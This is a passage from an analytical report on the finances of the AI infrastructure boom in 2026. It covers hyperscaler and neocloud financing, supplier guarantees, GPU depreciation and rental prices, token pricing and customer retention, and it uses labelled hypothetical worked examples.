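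The third difficulty is that the accounts mix AI with the older businesses. Google's cloud division earned $11.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $3.6 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That profit excludes the cost of developing Alphabet's general AI models, which the company records outside the cloud division. These central costs, together with losses at Alphabet's smaller ventures, reduced operating profit by $9.7 billion in the quarter, up from about $5.9 billion a year earlier. The increase offset about half of the growth in the cloud division's profit.

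AI can also raise or reduce advertising profit. Meta sells little computing, so its return on AI comes mostly from better-targeted advertisements, but its accounts do not separate this gain from ordinary growth. At Google, growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, which Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) attributes to users reading AI summaries instead of clicking on links. If that is right, some of Google's AI spending is defensive. Without it, Google might lose searches to a rival's chatbot, so the return should be measured against that loss rather than against last year's profit.

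Net profit is an even worse guide to what data centres earn. In the second quarter of 2026 Amazon reported $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mostly from its stake in Anthropic. None of this income came from running data centres, and it was nearly twice Amazon's highest quarterly operating profit.

### Oracle and CoreWeave

A company that borrows most of the money for its data centres must pay interest before its shareholders receive anything. Suppose Harbour Compute, the invented server business, needs $100 million and borrows $80 million of it at 10% interest. It owes $8 million of interest a year, however much the labs pay it.

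| Harbour's revenue, $ million | Operating profit | Shareholders' return without debt | Shareholders' return with debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 12% | 28% |
| 45 | 10 | 8% | 8% |
| 40 | 5 | 4% | −15% |

When Harbour borrows, its shareholders put in only $20 million and earn a high return at the original rent. If rents fall by a fifth, Harbour still has an operating margin of 12.5%, but its shareholders lose money.

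CoreWeave's interest costs have exceeded its operating profit. In 2024 it had revenue of $1.9 billion, an operating profit of about $320 million (a margin of 17%) and interest costs of about $360 million. In 2025 revenue rose to about $5.1 billion, but operating profit was close to zero and interest was about $1.2 billion. These losses do not prove that its finished data centres are unprofitable, because a neocloud that grows this fast pays interest on equipment before the equipment brings in rent. However, shareholders depend on the company finishing sites on time and refinancing its loans at tolerable rates.

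Oracle is financially stronger than CoreWeave but weaker than the hyperscalers. Its database and business software made most of its operating profit of $17.7 billion in the year to May 2025, which was nearly five times its interest bill of $3.6 billion. But its capex that year was slightly higher than its operating cash flow, and in the six months to November 2025 capex was $20.5 billion and operating cash flow $10.2 billion. Oracle's software profits can cover losses from a bad investment that would ruin a neocloud, but only up to a limit. The rating agency S&P Global expects negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for a group made up of the four hyperscalers, Oracle and SpaceX, with a recovery only by 2029.

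### How the builders pay

Cash from operations still pays for most of the hyperscalers' spending. Over the latest twelve months, the four companies' capex came to about 90% of their operating cash flow. The remaining 10% was not enough to cover dividends, share purchases and acquisitions, so they have had to find other funding.

Bonds are the simplest source of financing for companies with strong credit. In the third quarter Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, together about four and a half times its cash shortfall of $9.1 billion. It was probably preparing for the fourth quarter, when its guidance implies capex of $63–73 billion.

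A company pays no interest on new shares, but its existing shareholders own a smaller part of it afterwards. Business Standard reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion in total by selling new shares and that Meta is considering raising $95 billion. Alphabet's shares fell about 13% on the day after its results, which cut its value by $500 billion, to roughly $3.3 trillion. At that price, $85 billion of new shares would be about 2.5% of the company. A profitable company can easily manage dilution of that size, but Alphabet was buying back its own shares a year earlier.

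Leases let a builder use a data centre without paying for it up front. This reduces the current year's capex, but the builder must still pay the rent if demand falls. Alphabet had $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that had not yet started, along with purchase commitments of $924.4 billion, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). The purchase commitments, which cover chips, servers, electricity and video rights, equal about five years of Alphabet's operating cash flow.

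Private credit means loans from investment funds and insurers, which often lend against a single project. Meta uses it for data centres in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Meta has agreed to pay 20%, or $8.2 billion, and outside investors supply the other $32.8 billion. It will start paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029. Under the terms announced in October 2025, Meta can leave the Louisiana site after the first four years of its lease, but it must make a capped payment to investors if the site has lost too much value by then. Meta therefore keeps some of the risk, even though most of the cost does not appear in its capex. CoreWeave has borrowed more directly, from funds led by Blackstone and Magnetar, against its chips and customer contracts.

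Morgan Stanley expects the hyperscalers' new borrowing to fall from $238 billion in 2026 to $90 billion in 2028 as their operating cash flow grows by two thirds. This forecast depends on AI services growing about as fast as the companies hope. If operating cash flow in 2028 were 10% below the forecast, the four companies would have to borrow another $123 billion, more than doubling their new borrowing that year, or build less.

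### When the supplier finances the customer

Some of the money comes from companies that profit from the spending. Suppliers buy shares in the labs and also give guarantees, which require no cash at first and can support much larger deals.

Broadcom's $63 billion arrangement with Anthropic, announced in October 2026, shows how a guarantee works:

1. Banks and Blackstone provide the money for a new company set up for the deal.
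2. The new company buys AI chips from Broadcom, which records the sale as revenue when it delivers them.
3. The new company leases the chips to Anthropic. Anthropic gets computing capacity without paying for the chips in advance.
4. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders over several years.
5. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom absorbs losses that would otherwise fall on the lenders.

The guarantee turns a loan to a young, fast-changing company into something closer to a loan to Broadcom.

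A hypothetical example illustrates what Broadcom may be risking. Suppose all $63 billion goes on chips, Broadcom's gross margin on them is 55%, Anthropic is due to repay the lenders evenly over five years, and Broadcom guarantees the lenders against any loss. Broadcom would make a gross profit of about $35 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying after two years, it would still owe about $38 billion. If the chips then sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would have to cover the remaining $23 billion, about two thirds of its gross profit. If Anthropic stopped paying after six months and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would have to cover about $37 billion and would have been better off not making the sale.

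Alphabet has given similar promises on a larger scale to help other companies obtain data centres and power equipment. These came to $98.5 billion in September 2026, according to Rijo. Under a data centre backstop, Alphabet pays the building's owner if the tenant fails to. At the end of 2025 its guarantees for power equipment alone came to at most $5.7 billion, and Alphabet judged their fair value immaterial, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual accounts. Accounts therefore give little warning of these risks. A supplier reports the profit on a sale straight away but may report a loss on the guarantee only when the customer is already in trouble.

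### Ordinary vendor finance, or demand the seller has paid for

Manufacturers of aircraft and machinery have long helped customers to borrow. The manufacturers know what their products are worth second-hand and can often find another user more easily than a bank can. On this view, the AI deals are sensible because end users want more AI services than data centres can supply, new sites need tenants that lenders trust, and a supplier's guarantee gets a building finished a year or two earlier. The supplier takes a risk it understands and earns a profit on the extra sales.

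A sceptical reading is that a supplier that invests in its customers creates part of the demand it reports. Alphabet's order backlog of $567.7 billion includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. Outsiders cannot tell whether Crux would have signed the same contract without Google's money. Such deals also concentrate risk, because a chip designer that has invested in a lab, guaranteed its leases and counted on its orders would lose on all three at once if the lab failed.

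The best test of the readings is whether the customer could pay without the supplier's help. In 2026 Anthropic largely could. The money Google and Amazon paid for shares under this spring's agreements would cover only about one and a half quarters of its current compute bill, and its operations brought in cash in the first nine months of the year after paying for compute. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were far above its revenue, so outside money paid for most of its purchases, and some of that money came from suppliers. The sceptical reading is therefore stronger for OpenAI, even though ChatGPT's users are real.

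Microsoft's contracts suggest that demand also comes from customers other than the leading American AI labs. These customers accounted for all of the roughly $50 billion growth in its cloud backlog in the June 2026 quarter, according to The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026). But the backlog was almost unchanged in the following quarter, at $677 billion. Backlog figures also do not show how many of these customers rely on investors' money.

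### If a lab cannot pay

If the lab failed, its shareholders, who include its suppliers, would lose first. Amazon would have to reverse gains like the $53.4 billion it recorded in one quarter. Holders of the lab's loan notes might recover something, but a lab owns few assets that a lender could sell.

The next loss falls on whoever owns the data centre. Anthropic's commitment to Google equals about a fifth of Alphabet's backlog. If Anthropic stopped paying, Google would still own the chips and could rent them to someone else, so it would lose only the difference between the old rent and the new one. If a lab owed $10 billion a year for five more years and the cloud company could re-let the capacity at 40% less, the cloud company would lose $20 billion, not $50 billion. The discount could be much larger, because a large lab would release a lot of capacity at once, probably when other labs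 were also short of money.

A hyperscaler could survive this, and its shareholders would bear the loss through lower profits. A neocloud could absorb much less. Its shareholders could lose everything, and its lenders would then take over chips and buildings worth less than the loans. Where a supplier has given a guarantee, as Broadcom and Alphabet have, the supplier's shareholders would bear the loss up to the guaranteed amount.

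Lenders bear the remaining losses. Much private credit comes from insurers and pension funds, so some of the loss could reach people who have never bought a technology share. Nvidia and the memory makers would lose future orders, as well as any money they had invested in the failed lab or guaranteed on its behalf.

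## How long AI chips earn money

If a lab stops paying a data centre owner, the owner's loss depends on how long its chips can keep earning money. This may differ from how long the chips work and how long the owner takes to depreciate them.

A chip's physical life ends when it breaks. Its accounting life is the number of years over which its owner spreads its purchase cost. Its economic life ends when the rent it earns no longer covers the cost of running it, mainly electricity, space and repairs.

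An owner with limited electricity may replace a chip before its economic life ends. Suppose a data hall has power for 1,000 old chips or 500 new ones. The old chips each rent for $2.50 an hour and cost $0.50 an hour to run, so they earn $2,000 an hour in total. The new ones each rent for $8 and cost $1 to run, so they earn $3,500. If the new chips cost $50,000 each, the extra $1,500 an hour repays the $25 million in just under two years if rents stay the same. But in a shortage the owner may not be able to buy them. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) adds that new chips may also need new buildings, power supplies and cooling.

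### How often chips fail

Cloud companies usually retire chips that still work. According to *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026), Microsoft's Azure withdrew Nvidia's V100 graphics processing unit (GPU) eight years after the model's launch, and Google Cloud withdrew the P100 nine years after its launch. Many of the individual chips were younger than their model.

The most quoted failure rate, about 9% a year, comes from Meta's paper on training its Llama 3 model. In 54 days on 16,384 H100 chips, Meta recorded 419 unplanned interruptions, including 148 from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory. Zeoli objects that Meta counted interruptions to a job, and that a restart fixes most memory errors.

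The operators of Delta, a supercomputer at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, counted the cards they replaced, which gives a better measure. They replaced 0.36% of A100s a year and 0.82% of the newer H100s. At 0.82% a year, an owner would lose about 5% of its chips in six years, compared with 43% at 9% a year. But these rates are based on only six replacements among 1,056 cards, and the H100s were observed for only 146 days. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them had a double-bit error, a serious memory fault.

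None of these records covers Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100 and H200. Blackwell chips often run in much denser racks. Cloud companies have far more data on their own chips but publish little of it.

### The lives in the accounts

Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, compiled these lives from the companies' annual reports, which do not separate AI chips from other servers.

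| Company | Life of servers | Latest reported change | Effect in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, five for some | Some cut from six to five, January 2025 | Depreciation up $1.4 billion |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most raised to 5.5, January 2025 | Depreciation down $2.9 billion |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None in 2025 | |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None in the year to June 2026 | |
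| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five, January 2023 | Expenses down $20 million |

Amazon raised the assumed useful life of its servers from five years to six, then shortened it for some of them a year later, citing the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. On the day that cut was made, Meta lengthened its own estimate, which reduced its 2025 depreciation by about 13%. When Microsoft raised its estimate from four years to six in 2022, it cited software that let it run its servers more efficiently.

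The choice of depreciation period has a large effect on reported profit. A $30 billion fleet costs $5 billion a year in depreciation over six years, or $10 billion a year over three. If the fleet earns $12 billion a year after running costs, its owner reports an annual operating profit of $7 billion with the six-year period and $2 billion with the three-year period. If the owner assumes six years but the chips stop earning after three, it reports $21 billion of profit over those three years and then writes off the remaining $15 billion. The total profit is $6 billion under either assumption, but for three years shareholders would have seen more than three times the true profit.

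### Burry's criticism and the replies

In late 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of deliberately understating depreciation. He called it "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the largest companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, or about $59 billion a year. He argued that companies buying chips on a two- to three-year product cycle should not be lengthening the useful lives they assume for their equipment.

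Kress replied on Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call that A100s shipped about six years earlier were still running at full utilisation. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Both have an interest in showing that chips last, but a product cycle is a poor measure of useful life, since a new chip does not stop the old one from working.

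Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, defends the companies on accounting grounds. A useful life is each owner's estimate of how long it will use the equipment, so Amazon and Meta can differ without either being wrong. An owner that plans to sell early deducts the expected sale price from the cost it depreciates. If the owner of the $30 billion fleet expected to sell it for $12 billion after three years, it would record $6 billion of depreciation a year, not $10 billion. Managers who assume too long a life have to explain the loss later, as Amazon did when it recorded about $920 million of charges on equipment it retired early.

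These points rebut the charge of fraud better than the charge of overstated profits. Rajgopal argues that the accounting is not necessarily right just because old chips still work, and that depreciation should ideally follow the value a chip produces. Zeoli thinks depreciating chips over six years is about right, but that hyperscalers' margins are too high at present because a chip earns most of its money early.

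Suppose the $30 billion fleet lasts exactly six years and earns $14 billion after running costs in the first year, then $10 billion, $7 billion, $5 billion, $3 billion and $2 billion. Its total profit is $11 billion. With equal depreciation charges of $5 billion a year, its owner reports a $9 billion profit in the first year and losses in the last two. If the owner charged the cost in proportion to earnings, the first-year profit would be $3.8 billion. A company that buys more chips every year has a mostly young fleet, so its profits stay overstated for as long as the fleet keeps growing.

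A write-down might not correct this quickly. Under US accounting rules, a company writes down equipment only when the total undiscounted cash it expects from the equipment is less than the equipment's book value. The test usually covers a group of assets, so equipment expected to bring in more than its book value can offset equipment expected to bring in less.

### Rents since 2023

Rental prices provide an outside check on these estimates. SemiAnalysis collects the longest series by polling neoclouds and buyers (*The Great GPU Shortage*). The table shows the middle half of prices for what appear to be one-year H100 contracts, along with a composite of advertised and contract prices, from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

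| $ per H100 per hour | One-year contracts | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | |
| First quarter of 2024 | 2.50–3.10 | 5.78 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 3.91 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.84 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.80 |

Between early 2023 and October 2025, the midpoint of the contract range fell 44%, or about 21% a year. At that pace, an H100 would rent for about $0.75 an hour after six years, which might cover its running costs with little left over. This decline is the best evidence for Burry's criticism, and it was the latest available when he made it. The midpoint then rose 38% in five months.

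The composite index did not show that rise. It gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and is designed to filter out implausible jumps, so it may be slow to show a sudden change. It also does not measure how much capacity is available, so it could not show that on-demand H100s were sold out from February.

Other price trackers recorded the same reversal. Carmen Li, who runs the price tracker Silicon Data, said that rents fell across all chips in 2025, but that on-demand rents at neoclouds for the A100, H100 and B200 had risen 15–20% since January 2026 (theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*). Ornn, whose index tracks completed rentals, put the B200, a Blackwell chip, at $2.31 an hour in early March and $4.95 six weeks later. By 28 November the B200 rented for $9.52 and the B300, an improved version, for $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price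 Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

Rental prices for the same chip can differ widely. In mid-October, an index of neocloud transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). In late November, the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory, rented for $6.53. The memory can't explain such a large gap, so the figures probably cover different kinds of deal. Percentage changes within one series are more reliable than comparisons between series. Most of the indexes also rely on neoclouds, so they leave out many of the hyperscalers' private contracts, which make up most of the market.

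### Renewals, long contracts and resale

The Hopper renewals that Kress reported, at up to twice the original price, suggest that old chips kept their value, though Nvidia chose the example. Hopper is the generation that includes the H100 and H200. A counterexample came later in November, when Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). SpaceX is offering those chips for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate, according to Parekh's *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026). The discount is stronger evidence about demand than Anthropic's decision, which is weak evidence because Anthropic had already planned to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity.

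Long contracts show what owners and customers expect rents to be in later years. Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave was getting about $40 million a year per megawatt on deals of three to six months. IREN, another neocloud, was getting more than $20 million on three-year deals, and five-year deals paid between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. If rents start at $40 million and fall by a constant percentage each year, a five-year average of $18.5 million implies a fall of about 40% a year. That probably overstates the expected fall, because owners accept less for guaranteed income they can borrow against. IREN also signed the cheapest of these contracts, with Microsoft, in late 2025, when rents were near their low. Even so, neither side seems to expect the 2026 rents to last five years.

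Resale prices should be the most direct evidence of how long AI chips earn money, but few used chips are traded, and export controls distort their prices. The black-market price of a B300 rack, which includes a premium for evading those controls, reached $2.8 million in early November, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Later that month, sellers put thousands of B300s on the market after a new American rule restricted remote access by Chinese companies, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). Neither report helps much in estimating what an American data centre could get for a fleet of three-year-old chips.

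### Why old chips gain value in a shortage and lose it afterwards

Customers pay for the work a chip does, so an old chip's rent depends mainly on the cost of getting the same work done elsewhere. Suppose an old chip does one unit of work an hour and costs $0.60 an hour to run, while a new chip does five units an hour and costs its owner $5 an hour, including a fair return on the purchase price.

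While new chips are scarce, customers bid up the price of work, say to $2.50 a unit. The old chip then rents for $2.50 and earns $1.90 after $0.60 of running costs. If demand grows faster than supply, its rent can rise above what it was when the chip was new. When anyone can buy new chips, competition pushes the price towards $1 a unit. The old chip's rent falls by 60% and its earnings fall by 79%, to $0.40. Its resale price should fall with its earnings. If the next generation does the work for $0.50 a unit, the old chip's rent no longer covers its running costs and its owner should switch it off.

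*Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market*, a post by a company that lends against AI chips, explains that in early 2026 most Blackwell chips were already promised to hyperscalers, and more expensive memory and other components were raising the cost of new servers. Higher component costs support the rent on old chips even after a shortage ends. If the new chip costs its owner $7.50 an hour instead of $5, the old chip's rent only has to fall to $1.50.

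The supply of new chips is about to grow quickly. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. If a 2027 chip is twice as powerful as the earlier ones, that year's shipments will add about 1.8 times as much computing power as the previous two years' shipments combined.

### Prices at the end of 2026

Rents for Nvidia's newest chips fell in November 2026. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and the GB300, which combines a B300 with an Nvidia central processor, fell 10% that month, according to 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系* (2026). Parekh reports that Ornn's B300 index was 24% below its mid-October peak, while its H200 and B200 indexes were 16% and 9% below their peaks. SpaceX cut the rent on small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to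 $10–12, close to what its largest customers already paid.

Rents remained high compared with the previous year. B200 rents were still 48% higher than in late August, and H100 and H200 rents both rose in the week to 28 November. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX both rents out AI chips and rents them from others, responded to the SemiAnalysis figures. He said rents were still rising sharply for large clusters with fast links between chips, and that only clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper. He also said SpaceX urgently wanted to rent GB300s that were already running.

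Multi-year leases matter more to a data centre's owner. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) cites reports that prices on some of these leases fell 30–40% within a few weeks, and that AI companies were reselling rented capacity they could not use. Server makers were also cutting prices and shortening delivery times, a sign that equipment is easier to get. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply".

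The shortage was therefore still raising rents for old chips in early December, but it had begun to ease. The rise in rents during 2026 weakens the claim that a chip is worthless after three years, but it is little evidence of what a chip bought at 2026 prices will earn in its fourth or fifth year. The rent that SpaceX gets for its 50,000 H200s in early 2027 will be a useful test, because much of the next generation of chips will be arriving by then.

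## What customers pay for AI and whether they stay

Chip rents rose in 2026 while the price of the work done on the chips fell, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026). Frontier labs pay those rents and sell that work, so to keep their margins they must get more work out of each chip or persuade customers to keep paying extra for their models.

### How labs charge

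Most AI services charge businesses by the token, a piece of text usually three or four characters long. Customers pay separate prices for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026) explains that a chip can read a whole prompt in one pass but must run the entire model again for every token it writes. Writing ties up scarce fast memory for longer, and labs charge five or six times as much for output tokens.

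An AI agent, which works through a task in many steps, uses far more tokens than a chatbot because it rereads its earlier work at each step. An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and adds 2,000 at each of 30 steps reads about 1.2 million tokens in total, though its final record is only 70,000 tokens long. Labs reduce the cost of this rereading by discounting text they have recently processed, but the bill for a task can still rise while the price per token falls.

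Usage charges brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions brought in 21%, according to Sacra. When a subscriber paying $20 a month doubles their usage, the lab's costs rise but its revenue doesn't, so token prices matter most for business customers.

### Prices since 2024

The table gives some of Anthropic's list prices. The last column is the cost of one attempt at Rolfes's example office task, which takes 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens.

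| Model | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens | One attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 15 | 75 | $1.80 |
| Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 5 | 25 | $0.60 |
| Mythos 5, July 2026 | 10 | 50 | $1.20 |
| Sonnet 5.5, autumn 2026 | 2 | 10 | $0.24 |
| Opus 5.5, autumn 2026 | 4 | 20 | $0.48 |
| Fable 5.1, autumn 2026 | 10 | 50 | $1.20 |

Anthropic's most expensive model cost a third less in autumn 2026 than in March 2024, and its price had not changed since July. The price of a given level of ability has fallen much faster. Sonnet 5.5 is far more capable than Claude 3 Opus and costs 87% less.

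In the autumn, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with Fable 5.1 on a general test of ability at 40% of the cost per task, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Nineteen days later Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, which matched Fable 5.1 on most tasks at 40% of its price. Customers who always buy the best model have therefore seen small price cuts, while those who need a fixed standard of work see its price fall sharply every few months.

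The price customers pay falls somewhere in between. No single token price covers the whole market (Phillips, 2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*). One widely used source is Ramp, a corporate card company that publishes data on its American customers' AI spending. The average price its customers paid per token fell 41% between March and September 2026, according to *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). At that pace it would fall about 65% in a year. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, cites a 13-fold fall over a year, or 92%, which is probably closer to the fall in price for a fixed level of ability. The average can also fall without any lab changing its prices, if customers move to cheaper models or run agents that reread a lot of discounted text.

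### When a price cut pays for itself

A lab's usage revenue is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens it sells. If it cuts the price by 20%, it must sell 25% more tokens to earn the same revenue. If it cuts the price by 50%, it must sell twice as many. Economists measure how strongly use responds to price with the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in use divided by the percentage fall in price. A small price cut raises revenue only if the elasticity is above 1.

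Use of AI can grow quickly while spending on it falls. Optimists often cite the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal, but the paradox concerns use rather than spending.

A price cut has to increase use by more to raise profit than to raise revenue, because the lab has to pay for the extra computing. If serving customers costs 15 cents per dollar of sales, a 20% price cut reduces the gross profit on tokens that used to sell for a dollar from 85 cents to 65 cents, so the lab needs 31% more use to earn the same gross profit. If serving costs 50 cents, it needs 67% more. A lab can avoid this problem if its serving costs fall as fast as its prices.

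Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 shows how hard it is to measure price elasticity. Lower prices reduced revenue by $600 million, a figure that covers "price reductions introduced as part of new model versions and contractual discounts", as quoted by Nolan. The same use at the old prices would have brought in $17.6 billion instead of $17.0 billion, so the cuts averaged 3.4%. At the old prices, sales would have grown 52% from the second quarter. Dividing 52 by 3.4 gives an elasticity of about 15, which is not believable because better models and new customers would have brought much of that growth without any cuts.

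The price cuts paid for themselves if they caused at least $600 million of the $6.0 billion increase in use, measured at the old prices. That tenth of the increase corresponds to an elasticity of about 1, and whether demand is that elastic is in dispute. Anthropic gave up $600 million on the tokens it sold, but the net effect of the cuts on its revenue could have been positive or negative. To find out, an analyst would need to compare the use of models whose prices fell with the use of similar models whose prices did not.

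Ramp's data allow a rougher test. Tunguz (2026) reports in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that token use among Ramp's customers grew 11.1-fold while their spending grew 4.7-fold. The average price per token therefore fell 58%, so 2.4-fold growth in use would have kept spending level. Again, much of the extra growth had causes other than price.

More recent figures are weaker. The average price fell 21% in October, so use had to grow 27% to keep spending level. It grew only slightly more than that, as spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Kedrosky reports that spending has also gone flat on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models through one account. He concludes that elasticity is falling towards zero. But if it were zero, spending would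 fall as fast as prices, so flat spending suggests an elasticity nearer 1.

Neither source covers the whole market. Ramp's customers are disproportionately technology companies, and few of the largest corporations use it. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose 14% in October, from $71 billion to $81 billion, according to 虎嗅网, while Ramp recorded an increase of 0.5%. Sales to large companies and through cloud marketplaces could explain the gap. The slowdown among technology firms may be real, but it had not yet slowed Anthropic's growth much.

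### Do customers stay?

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% in September 2026, according to Rijo. This means that the customers it had a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much as they had then.

The 900% retention figure is extraordinary, but it mostly measures growth in spending. If a third of the customers had left and the rest had increased their spending 13.5-fold, retention would also be 900%. The figure also covers a year in which many companies used AI agents seriously for the first time. Once customers' spending grows more slowly, retention will be a better measure of whether they stay.

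Anthropic depends heavily on large accounts. About 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September, and together they brought in $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. About 40 million other customers brought in the rest. The five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months and 21% in the third quarter. If they were the same five throughout, their share was about 29% in the first half, so Anthropic is becoming less dependent on them. They were still spending about $14 billion a year.

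Because most customers can leave at any time, Anthropic has offered cheaper tokens to companies that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending, according to Kahn. Its contracted future revenue rose 28% in the third quarter, from $10.8 billion to $13.8 billion, but total revenue rose 47%, so growth is still coming mainly from customers without long-term contracts.

Many businesses already have a second supplier. In October, 44.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for some AI service, so at least 28.6% must have paid both labs. That is half of those that bought any AI. Moving work between two suppliers is much easier than finding a new one, especially for a company that buys tokens and can switch models with a small software edit.

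Customers sometimes switch AI providers for reasons other than price or quality. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Labs that sell their own applications may lose other customers this way.

Spending on OpenAI's recent models suggests that some customers switch quickly and others stay. GPT-6 Astra took 23.9% of spending on OpenRouter soon after its September launch, while GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November, took 5.9% at the same point after its launch. Between the two launches, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached 33.4% in its fourth week. These shares are for single models, so they don't include customers who may have stayed with older OpenAI models. OpenRouter also makes switching unusually easy, so its shares probably move more than those of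 the whole market.

OpenAI's total revenue was steadier. It grew nearly 50% in the third quarter, then stayed flat for two months. A Wall Street Journal report attributed this partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Revenue did not visibly fall, though two months is a short period to judge by. ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users by December, and they are less likely than developers to change supplier every month.

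### Competition from open-weight models

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, so several hosting companies can sell the same one. Competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the model, and none of the hosting companies has to recover the cost of training it.

The best open-weight models were still some months behind the best closed ones in late 2026. That lag protects a lab that replaces its models quickly. By Lorica's figures, models older than six months bring in less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, so an open-weight model six months behind would match only those older models. But many customers do not need the newest model, and each new open-weight release lowers the price they have to pay.

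Some barriers to using these models are falling. The Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the American company Fireworks hosts it in the United States without keeping customers' data. The coding tool Cursor built its own model, Composer 2.5, on an earlier Kimi model, which reduced its dependence on the labs. Amazon released its first open-weight model, Ergo, in early December.

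Price per token is a poor way to compare a cheap model with a more reliable one. Rolfes proposes the cost per completed task, which counts failed attempts:

cost per completed task = (cost of one attempt + cost of a failure × (1 − success rate)) ÷ success rate

Suppose Opus 5.5 completes the example task 90% of the time and an open-weight model completes it 80% of the time. Suppose also that a host charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $7 per million output tokens for the open-weight model. The output price is the middle of Rolfes's estimate of what it costs to run a frontier model. One attempt costs 48 cents on Opus 5.5 and 17 cents on the open-weight model.

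| Cost of each failure to the customer | Opus 5.5, per completed task | Open-weight model, per completed task |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.53 | $0.21 |
| $1 | $0.64 | $0.46 |
| $5 | $1.09 | $1.46 |
| $17 | $2.42 | $4.46 |

Rolfes assumes that each failure costs $17, or about ten minutes of an employee's time. At that cost, the open-weight model is cheaper only if it succeeds at least 88.4% of the time. If a failure costs less than about $2.30, the model is cheaper even with a success rate of 80%.

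The comparison depends on invented success rates, as do Rolfes's own results. It also assumes that a person has to deal with every failure. Software developers can often run automatic tests that catch a bad answer, then try again for a few cents. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, so cheap models could do well in the labs' largest market. Rolfes argues, however, that a model that misunderstands a task once will probably do so again, so retries help less than the formula implies.

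Rolfes also thinks that the cheapest models sell below cost and that their prices will have to rise. This looks doubtful, given DeepSeek's high estimated margin. If low prices cover costs, they could last indefinitely.

Customers have so far spent most of their money on the best models. The labs' premium models took 69.5% of spending among Ramp's customers in October, up from 67.7% a month earlier. Open-weight models may be affecting the labs' prices more than the labs' share of spending.

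### What customers get for their money

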